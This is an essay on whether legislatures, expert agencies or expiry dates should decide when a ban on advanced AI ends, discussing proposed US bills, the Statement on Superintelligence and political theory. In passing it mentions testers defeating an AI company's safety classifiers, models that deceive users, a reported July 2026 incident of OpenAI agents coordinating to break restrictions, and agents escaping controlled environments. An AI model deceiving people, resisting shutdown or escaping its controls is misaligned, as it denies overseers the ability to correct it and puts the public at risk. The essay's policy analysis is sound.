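# Legislatures versus expert agencies as the authority to end a technology prohibition

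## What has to be decided when a technology ban ends, and who can decide it?

A technology prohibition is a law that forbids people to build, sell or use a technology. Legislators intend some prohibitions to be permanent and others to last only while the technology seems too dangerous or too poorly understood. A temporary prohibition is incomplete unless someone has the power to decide that it should end. That power can belong to an elected legislature, an agency staffed by experts, or the two acting together.

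Most supporters of a ban on general autonomous AI want it to be temporary. General autonomous AI can do most kinds of intellectual work and pursue goals over long periods without human direction. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines it by the combination of three properties: independence of action, breadth of tasks, and competence at them. A Go-playing program has competence without breadth, while a small language model has breadth but little competence or independence. Aguirre would ban only AI that combines all three and allow the rest, which he calls Tool AI, to be developed under regulation. The American and British bills that Perrigo described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) target artificial superintelligence, a more advanced form of AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

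An exit clause is the part of a law that sets how, when and by whose decision a ban ends. If a legislature leaves it out, a later legislature can still repeal the ban if it is an ordinary statute, but nobody has the job of checking whether the reasons for the ban still hold. Few supporters of a halt ask for a permanent one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to hold superintelligence back until researchers have dealt with the risks, which they think could take decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for "years, decades, or centuries". Yet Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that writers have focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end, and that some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier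 to any agreement.

Some authors think humanity should never build certain systems, which is one reason to leave out an exit clause. Another is that the clause gives every firm with money at stake a condition to target, and Finke expects such firms to work at satisfying its wording regardless of its purpose. Finke adds that someone could also spend resources to keep the limits in place after safe development has become possible.

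### What there is to decide

One decision is how much of the ban to end. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, for loosening a limit, from a termination condition, for ending it permanently. If the law caps the computing power that a developer may use to train a model, relaxing the limit means raising that cap, perhaps several times over many years. A ban on a whole class of systems could also end for one supervised project before it ends for everyone, though *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open which conditions would make such an exception safe.

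The legal instrument also affects who can end a ban. A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and only another statute can repeal it. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under a power the legislature has granted it (delegation). The agency can normally withdraw the rule by going through its procedure again, and courts can review the result. A trigger finding is an official finding of fact that ends or changes a ban. The legislature sets that consequence in advance, and the official only certifies that the fact has come about.

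Although a trigger finding looks like the modest option, how much it leaves an official to decide depends on the fact the official must find. An official has almost nothing to decide if the fact is "every licensed laboratory has filed a shutdown test report," but nearly everything if it is "general autonomous AI is safe enough to build," because "enough" doesn't specify a measurable level of safety. Finke describes this as a trade-off between accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when it has been met.

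A robustness trial that Finke recounts shows how a precise condition can go wrong. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues (2025) offered testers money to make an AI system produce harmful output across ten test cases. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten, although testers succeeded on many individual cases. Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public, and within five days several people had beaten every stage of it. If a statute had ended a ban on the condition that "no tester defeats every case", an honest official would have certified that the condition was met after the closed trial, and the public challenge would have discredited the certificate within days of the ban ending. A vaguer standard would have let the official consider whether the trial was hard enough, but it would also have given the official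 more power.

The last matter to decide is what happens to the ban if nobody acts. Some bans continue until somebody ends them, and others expire unless somebody renews them. Legislatures leave most subjects alone in most years, so this default will often determine whether a ban continues. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) supports the idea and lists what a date alone does not settle, namely which developments would justify ending the moratorium early, changing its scope or extending it.

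### Five arrangements

The authority to end a ban can be arranged in five basic ways. The example clauses below are simplified and use the United States Congress as the legislature.

| Arrangement | Example clause | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature alone decides | "This ban stays in force until Congress enacts a law that expressly ends it." | The ban continues |
| An agency decides under a statutory standard | "This ban ends when the Agency finds that developers can build general autonomous AI without unreasonable risk to the public." | The ban continues |
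| An agency recommends and the legislature ratifies | "This ban ends if the Agency recommends ending it and Congress approves by joint resolution." | The ban continues |
| An agency decides unless the legislature objects | "This ban ends 180 days after the Agency finds the risk acceptable, unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval." | The ban continues until the Agency makes its finding, and then ends |
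| The ban expires on a date | "This ban ends on 31 December 2036 unless Congress renews it." | The ban ends |

A joint resolution is a measure that has the force of law once both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

The simplest design to draft lets only the legislature end the ban. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, for example, would halt the building of data centres until Congress passes certain protective laws and one of them "expressly terminates the moratorium". Nobody can lift such a ban by reinterpreting a standard. But no official has a duty to bring the evidence forward, and Congress may be busy, divided or uninterested when the evidence changes.

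Giving the decision to an agency puts it with people who can interpret the evidence. Sanders and Casar propose something similar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules and review processes in place. But experts and the public they work for can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Finke considers a treaty whose limits end when a council of experts approves, and argues that governments might come to reject the council's decision. They may weigh mass unemployment against rarer catastrophes differently than the council does, or be more or less cautious about the same estimate of risk. Finke expects governments to foresee this and be less willing to sign.

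Under ratification, the expert agency and the legislature must both agree to end the ban, so either can keep it in place. Finke recommends a similar arrangement at the international level, where a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and these would take effect only if the parties accepted them. Finke's reason is that the organisation, deciding alone, could set conditions that are too lax or too strict.

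The objection procedure uses the same two bodies as ratification but can give the opposite result. If the agency favours ending the ban and Congress is too divided to pass anything about AI, the ban stays under ratification but ends under the objection procedure, even though no member has voted to end it. A simple majority in each house may also not be enough to object, because a joint resolution goes to the president, who normally appoints the agency's head. If the president backs the agency and vetoes the resolution, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

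An expiry date leaves no dispute about whether the condition for ending a ban has been met. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability but low on accuracy, because the date isn't tied to the state of safety research. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the final years preparing a larger push, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal can time their efforts to the same date. Arms control has nevertheless long used expiry dates. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years, with provision for a five-year extension.

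Drafters can combine these. Finke proposes an AI agreement that runs for five years while the new organisation works out its conditions. If the parties then cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. But if they also deadlock over the extension, the agreement would, on a plain reading, expire, and the limits would end although nobody had found that ending them was safe. Past treaties offer little help. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and none contains criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

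### Mistaken lifting and mistaken retention

Whoever decides can make the mistake of ending a ban when the technology is not safe enough (mistaken lifting) or keeping it when the technology is safe enough (mistaken retention). For many products, a legislature can treat the two mistakes alike and fix either one later. For example, a regulator who approves a bad drug can withdraw it. People will have died, but the drug will be mostly gone from the shelves within a year.

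Ending a ban on AI may not be reversible, for three reasons. The most concrete is that models can be copied. Training a model produces a set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting its own model can monitor and limit use, revoke access, update the safeguards, and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy, and the new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. If a legislature reinstated its ban the following month, copies would already be on hard drives in other countries.

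Another reason is commercial and political. Aguirre objects to building a system first and judging its safety afterwards because a system built at great expense creates enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to steal or leak it.

The most serious and most disputed reason comes from Scher and colleagues, who argue that the hardest problems in making AI pursue its developers' intended goals will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, there may be no legislature left to reinstate the ban after a failure. They base this argument on the current state of the field, in which developers cannot reliably stop models from lying to users or prevent users from bypassing safeguards through prompts, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks such systems will stay controllable has no reason to accept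 this part of the argument, but the point about copying still applies.

Some ways of lifting a ban may be reversible. If the law first permits only hosted models, under heavy security and with no release of weights, the developer can still shut the system down as long as nobody steals the weights and the system does not resist. The argument that a mistaken lifting is final therefore applies much more strongly to ending a whole ban at once than to loosening it in steps.

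Keeping a ban that should end also does harm, as supporters of a ban admit. Aguirre grants that a ban would delay cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost". Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits, losses for industry and financial markets, and the surrender of the American lead in AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) records a stronger objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

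Aguirre argues that people can still collect nearly all the benefits later if they wait, but may lose everything if they rush. This is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but less so for anyone who dies in the meantime of something a cure would have prevented. It also assumes that the ban holds while everyone waits, and Aguirre expects caps on computing power to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. How to weigh ending the ban too late against ending it too early depends on these assumptions.

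Keeping a ban by mistake is also harder to notice than lifting one by mistake. When lifting a ban goes wrong, there may be victims and headlines. Under a ban, nobody builds the forbidden system, so nobody can observe that it would have been harmless. Finke makes the related point that a period with few or no AI accidents under restrictions is only weak evidence that unrestricted development would be safe.

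### The Superintelligence Statement

The best-known exit condition for an AI ban comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon were among those who backed its call for a ban on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The petition has since gathered 71,390 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

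Broad scientific consensus is a technical condition and public buy-in is a democratic one, but the signatories name no body to judge either. Someone would have to decide who counts as a scientist for this purpose and how many dissenters would make a consensus less than broad. Public buy-in could mean support in an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in the legislature, and these can disagree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is fair evidence that buy-in is missing today, but it doesn't establish how much support would count as buy-in.

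The wording also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it *can* be. Computer scientists can judge whether a safe method exists, but they have no special authority on whether companies and governments will stick to it. The phrase "not lifted before" also makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. Even if both were met, the ban would remain until somebody with the power to end it did so.

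The Statement's exit condition also drew criticism, in an exchange collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" condition worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it in practice. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the Statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

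Tegmark's reply is a good defence of signing a petition, but it doesn't help a drafter, who has to define the terms sooner or later. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, given what we would lose by going without the technology. Deciding what level is acceptable requires a value judgement, even though the condition looked purely scientific.

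Scher and colleagues describe what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. In their proposal, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. Because the council's members are states, each country would still have to decide whether its legislature, an expert agency or its head of government tells its delegate how to vote.

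## Who would end the AI bans now proposed in the US Congress?

Sanders's data centre moratorium, proposed in March 2026, would leave Congress to decide whether to end it. Sanders and Casar would ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause work on less powerful systems until a new department can regulate them. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the oldest of the three bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and leave Congress to decide what to do about the results. None of these bills has become law.

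| Bill | What it would forbid | What would end the restriction | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A law that expressly ends the moratorium | The moratorium continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the ban | Developing or deploying artificial superintelligence | No stated exit, so Congress would have to repeal it | The ban continues |
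| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the pause | Developing the most advanced AI below that level | A new department is running and has rules in place | The pause continues |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Releasing an advanced system without joining a federal testing programme | The programme expires after seven years unless Congress renews it | The programme ends |

### A moratorium that only another law can end

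Sanders's moratorium would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre, but companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. The term covers any site where companies develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* describes the aim as buying time until Congress sets rules on problems such as worker displacement and environmental strain.

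To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws requiring the federal government to review AI products before release and ensure that they do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains. New data centres would have to create union jobs without public subsidy, and without raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Nearby communities would need the power to reject them.

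The most important legal condition is that one of these laws must expressly end the moratorium. Without it, a construction company could argue in court that existing laws on electricity prices, jobs and product safety already met every requirement on the list. If a judge agreed, the moratorium would end even though no member of Congress had voted to end it. The list cannot bind a later Congress, which could validly repeal the moratorium in a single sentence without enacting any of the protections. In practice, the list is a public statement of what Sanders wants in exchange for ending the moratorium, and members who settled for less would have to explain why.

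The list is also a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. In the bill's findings, Sanders quotes the *Statement on Superintelligence*'s demand for broad scientific consensus, but the exit clause does not require that consensus. Congress could satisfy the safety part of the list by setting up a review procedure that had not yet reviewed anything. Yet even if researchers solved every problem of controlling AI next year, the moratorium would stand until Congress had also dealt with wages and electricity bills. That would be mistaken retention if safety were the moratorium's only purpose, but Sanders intends it to serve other purposes too.

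The Secretary of Energy would report to Congress every quarter on each data centre, under eleven headings including water use, noise, wages and finances. None covers what the AI models inside can do or whether they are safe. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, but only to check compliance with the moratorium and the reporting rules. Congress alone would decide whether to end the moratorium, but it would receive little of the evidence it needs to decide.

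Under the bill's export section, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those on Sanders's list. Because the Secretary runs the controls, the Secretary would in practice decide whether, say, a Dutch statute on worker protection is comparable. Each finding that a country qualifies would open that market without a vote in Congress. So even this bill, the clearest case of legislative control among the three, contains something close to a trigger finding. The export controls also have no termination clause of their own, so they would continue after Congress ended the moratorium at home unless Congress repealed them too.

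### A pause that ends when a department is ready

Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence bill on 23 September 2026. When Sanders announced it three weeks earlier, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The ban has no stated end. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce it and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

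The pause is a separate measure for systems below that level. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would cover any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations). It would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Sanders and Casar add in their summary that the department must also have processes for reviewing models.

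These conditions concern the regulator, so the pause could end without anyone finding that advanced AI is safe, or even safer than when the pause began. A licensing system would then replace the pause, under which the department would judge safety and lift the restriction for one company and one product at a time. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

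Sanders and Casar's summaries do not name an official who would certify that the department is ready. If the law left this open, the department would most likely certify its own readiness, and its head would sit in the president's cabinet. This would give the president considerable control over the pause. A president who disliked it could fill the posts quickly and have the department issue short, permissive rules, which might end the pause within months, while one who wanted to keep it could leave posts empty. Congress would also have some control, because the department could not hire without the money Congress gave it. Since large departments always have some vacancies, someone would also have to decide how many a fully staffed department could have.

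Scientists would have less power than Sanders's description of the bill suggests. In the press release published as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders promised safety rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country". According to the sponsors' summary, however, the department would make the rules, and an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give independent scientific and technical advice. The board could embarrass a secretary who ignored its advice, at least if the advice were public, but it could not stop the secretary from declaring the department ready.

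The department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal, would also let an agency order a stop. An agency that can issue such an order can usually withdraw it, so unless the law provides otherwise, the agency also decides when the stop ends. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would give officials less discretion, because Congress itself would approve the largest AI companies.

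### A testing programme that reports to Congress

Hawley's bill forbids much less. Under the U.S. Senate text, a developer may not release an advanced AI system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and handing over what the department asks for, which can include the system's code, training data and weights. A violation costs at least $1 million a day. But the prohibition doesn't depend on the test results, so a developer that takes part could release a system that did badly on every test. A developer could also go on using the system internally, since under the bill it is deployed only when people outside the company get access.

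The test results would inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, covering standards, licensing and whether the country needs a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including nationalisation. Experts would therefore have to bring the evidence to Congress, a duty they lack under Sanders's moratorium, but Congress would not have to vote on the plan.

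The programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, but the rule against releasing systems outside the programme has no expiry date. Read literally, the rule might then forbid every release, because developers would have no programme to take part in. A court would more probably conclude that the rule had lapsed with the programme, since Congress is unlikely to have intended a testing law to become a total ban. The drafters could settle the matter by adding one sentence. The expiry date is a larger weakness, because testing would end by default, whatever the latest tests had found.

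### Changing the definition instead of ending the ban

A ban applies only to what the law defines, so whoever controls the definition can narrow the ban without ending it. For example, the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. If an agency raised that threshold to 10²⁷, a developer planning to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations could start the next day. The pause would still be law, and no official would have made any finding about the system's safety. If the agency kept raising the threshold above what developers planned to use, the pause would not stop any of them.

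A change in Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence moves the decision about some AI systems from Congress to an agency. Their summary from early September defined it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, the definition in the Orlando Advocate was AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Suppose a company builds general autonomous AI that does most intellectual work as well as a skilled person but no better. The permanent ban covers this system under the earlier wording, so only Congress can allow it. Under the later wording, the ban covers it only if it could also destroy or disempower humanity. Otherwise, the department could approve it once the pause was over.

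Officials at the department would have to apply the definition even if they could not amend it. For example, they might measure "most domains" with a list of 100 kinds of intellectual work. A new system that beats people at 55 of them would count as superintelligence, and the ban would apply. If officials then added 20 kinds of work that AI does badly, the same system would beat people at 55 out of 120, or 46%, and fall outside the ban. The officials could defend the longer list as a better measurement, and they might be right. A court might reject their reading, and the Supreme Court changed the law on judicial deference to such readings in 2024. But few developers would wait for a court when the penalty can be 20 years in prison. Most would probably ask the department in advance, and its answers would become the working definition.

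Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. This ban leaves even more to interpretation. Scher and colleagues observe that developers cannot reliably stop today's models from lying to users, so a strict reading of "deceive humans" would cover many chatbots already on sale. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests a looser reading. The department would have to decide how much deception brings a product under the ban.

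Hawley's bill appears to deal with this problem. Two guides to pending legislation, Congress Docket and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, put its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, changing that definition requires a rule from the Secretary of Energy and then the approval of Congress, so an official alone could not nullify the law by redefining what it covers.

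A threshold that only Congress can change can also become obsolete. Hawley's bill requires the Secretary's plan to allow for AI methods becoming more efficient. If developers learned to build an equally capable system with a tenth of the computing power, one that used to take 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 2 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law. The Secretary could not bring it back under the law without Congress. Requiring a vote for every change therefore stops officials from lifting the ban themselves, but technical progress could still free some systems from it. A drafter who worried more about lifting the ban by mistake than about keeping it by mistake could let the agency widen the definition alone but require a vote of Congress to narrow it.

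### The arguments over a permanent ban

Supporters of the superintelligence bill start from the concern that, without a law, a company that announces a pause also decides when it ends. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to that promise. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors cite a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

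These are good reasons to take the decision away from the companies, but weaker reasons for a ban without an end. Sanders justifies the ban by saying that humanity cannot fully control such systems, which may not always be true. Some of the bill's supporters speak in more limited terms. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, called the ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Someone with either view could just as easily support a ban with an exit clause. The best argument for omitting the clause is that companies would have no condition to target.

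Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". The most common objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If they are right, the ban's exit clause should depend partly on what other countries do. Sanders and Casar would have the government seek international agreements, but their summaries do not make the ban depend on reaching one.

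Sanders answers with the example of Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The example shows that rivals can agree on limits, but not that one of them should accept the limits first, because Reagan's treaty bound both countries.

### Prospects after the November elections

The superintelligence bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide. Sanders's data centre moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it and had made no further progress by May. Republicans control Congress, and the superintelligence bill is very unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times, since lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules.

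Voters will elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the Democrats won either chamber, they would control its committees and could give the bills hearings. But most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, could veto whatever passed. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If Congress overrode a veto and created the Department of Artificial Intelligence, Trump would choose its first secretary and so would probably determine when the pause ended.

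The same voting rules would make a ban hard to repeal. If the ban is in an ordinary statute, Congress would need either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

Opinion on AI does not divide neatly by party, which gives the narrower bills somewhat better chances. A wider bill summarised by the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, contains an evaluation programme with the same name as Hawley's, in the same department. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from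 41% a year earlier. That concern may help the data centre moratorium, though people can worry about pollution without wanting to halt construction.

Meanwhile, the executive branch is making AI policy without waiting for these bills. In June, Trump signed an order under which developers can choose to share new models with the government before release. He has also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal AI policy. The order bans nothing, so it needs no provision for ending a ban, and any later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

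## Should elected representatives or technical experts judge whether the risk is acceptable?

People who agree on how dangerous a technology is can still disagree about whether to permit it. If ending a ban on general autonomous AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several diseases, one member of Congress might think the risk worth taking and another might not. Philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether knowing more about a danger gives anyone the right to decide for other people. Much of the modern debate grew out of nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

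### The case for elected representatives

The argument for leaving the decision to a legislature has three premises:

1. Whether a ban should end depends on how much risk people should bear, and for what benefit, as well as on how large the risk is.
2. Experts know more than other people about the size of the risk, but they have no special authority on how much of it others should bear.
3. When a decision binds everyone and depends on a value judgement, the people who make it should answer to everyone.

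If all three are true, elected representatives should decide and experts should advise them.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that technical knowledge alone does not qualify people to rule. Under guardianship, or rule by a specially qualified minority, the guardians would also need moral knowledge of what the public good is and the will to pursue it. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence of technical knowledge but no evidence of the other two. An AI researcher may know exactly how often a model resists being shut down and still be no better than a nurse or a farmer at judging whether new medicines justify a 1% chance of catastrophe.

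Shaveko disputes this in *The democracy and substantive justice*, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is probably true of individuals, but a legislature that wants to hand such people a decision needs a way to identify them, and scientific qualifications don't measure those virtues and skills. Dahl also argued that only the people can say who belongs to the elite, which would return the choice to voters.

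The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the argument that experts should decide simply because they are more likely to be right. A supporter of expert rule could make this argument without claiming that experts have moral knowledge. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund compares it to the reasoning "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." Even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, that would not make them legitimate rulers over everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise.

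Reasonable people can doubt AI experts' judgement without denying their expertise. Estlund worried about giving more power to the educated because they might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement, even after researchers had controlled for obvious ones such as race and class. Citizens could worry about two such traits in AI experts. Many of the best-informed people have worked for the companies whose products a ban would forbid, and others entered the field because they already believed that AI could kill everyone.

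The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Estlund, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy. Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would defeat democracy along with every other plausible system. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people too. He holds that some bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best does not make them legitimate.

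According to Estlund, majority rule puts nobody formally and permanently under the rule of particular other people, since someone who loses one vote may win the next. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that this defence carries over from direct democracy to representative government. Their doubt has some merit, because the 535 voting members of Congress have powers that other citizens lack. The members' main advantage over a panel of experts is that voters can replace them.

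Estlund's argument also has limited force against an agency that Congress creates, because such an agency gets its power from elected representatives, who can take it back, and not from its expertise. The argument rules out a council of scientists that appoints itself, but it rules out delegation only if a legislature cannot pass on its right to decide along with the job. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, defends independent agencies but concedes that elected officials "cannot transfer their own legitimacy". Majone counts this loss of legitimacy as a drawback of delegation, and in some cases the largest one.

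In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave a separate reason for leaving some decisions to politics. Scientists can state some questions of fact precisely but cannot answer them, and Weinberg called these questions trans-scientific. One was whether 150 millirem of radiation, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted, raises the mutation rate in mice. Extrapolating from high doses suggested a rise of 0.5%, and researchers would need about 8 billion mice to test for an effect that small at the 95% confidence level. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at around one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would require running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and no one could prove that the calculation included every way a reactor can fail.

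AI testers can repeat a test far more cheaply than engineers can run a reactor, so running enough trials is less of an obstacle for them. A bigger obstacle is that the list of possible failures is incomplete. Ten million clean runs in a laboratory are weak evidence of safety if the system behaves differently outside it, or if nobody thought to test for the dangerous behaviour.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, suggested separating the questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The difference matters when drafting an exit clause, because a ban that ends only when scientists answer an unanswerable question is in effect permanent. If the question only requires better methods, an agency can wait for them.

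Weinberg thought the right procedure depended on the kind of question. In the dispute over a proposed supersonic airliner, scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer. They were less sure how the engine exhaust would affect the ozone layer, so Weinberg favoured formal hearings on that issue, in which each side questions the other's experts. Such hearings also push scientists to admit what they don't know. Weinberg noted that neither side in a bitter argument over low doses of radiation had been willing to say that the question was unresolvable. The decision whether to go ahead with the airliner depended on values, so it belonged to the political process.

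When small experiments raised doubts about the emergency cooling of American reactors, the dispute became public before specialists had resolved it, and Weinberg feared that political pressure would force a bad decision. But public debate may also have made reactors safer. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, long built pressurised water reactors without containment shells because they did not consider a catastrophic accident credible. Weinberg gives the American public some credit for the country's greater emphasis on safety, but acknowledges that an influential American committee of reactor safety experts could also explain it. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether voters or experts deserve the credit.

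### The case for an expert agency

Supporters of an agency can start from the consequences of getting the decision wrong:

1. A mistake in either direction could cost many lives, and a mistaken lifting may be irreversible.
2. Avoiding mistakes takes specialised knowledge, continuous attention, and commitments that survive elections.
3. A legislature can create an agency with these qualities more easily than it can acquire them itself.

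On this view, the legislature should set a standard and let the agency decide when the technology meets it.

Knowledge is the most obvious of these advantages, but Majone doesn't think it can explain delegation by itself. Politicians write very detailed tax laws, and parliamentary committees hire consultants or use their own specialists. Congress could do the same for AI. Finding time is harder than finding expertise. Legislators who spend a month refining the rules for AI tests have a month less for everything else. They also find it harder to agree as a law becomes more specific and its costs become clearer. An agency with one job can follow the evidence every week and adapt its rules as testing methods change. Majone also discusses a less respectable motive for delegating, which is that legislators can blame the agency when something goes wrong.

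Majone favors delegating mainly because elected politicians struggle to make credible promises. A new majority can reverse what the old one did, and politicians gain little from policies that succeed only after the next election. Majone's example is water and power companies, which can't move their pipes or power lines once they have built them. Politicians can therefore win votes by forcing prices below cost, and companies that foresee this won't invest enough. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some historians think they did so because cities could not credibly promise stable rules.

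An AI ban creates a similar problem. Learning to control a powerful system might take a laboratory ten years of expensive research. Few investors will pay for it if they expect Congress to keep the ban whatever the results show. And if developers expect Congress to end the ban before an election to boost the economy, they will prepare for that date and neglect the safety standard. An agency that applies a fixed standard, and whose members never face voters, could more credibly promise to end the ban when the standard is met and not before.

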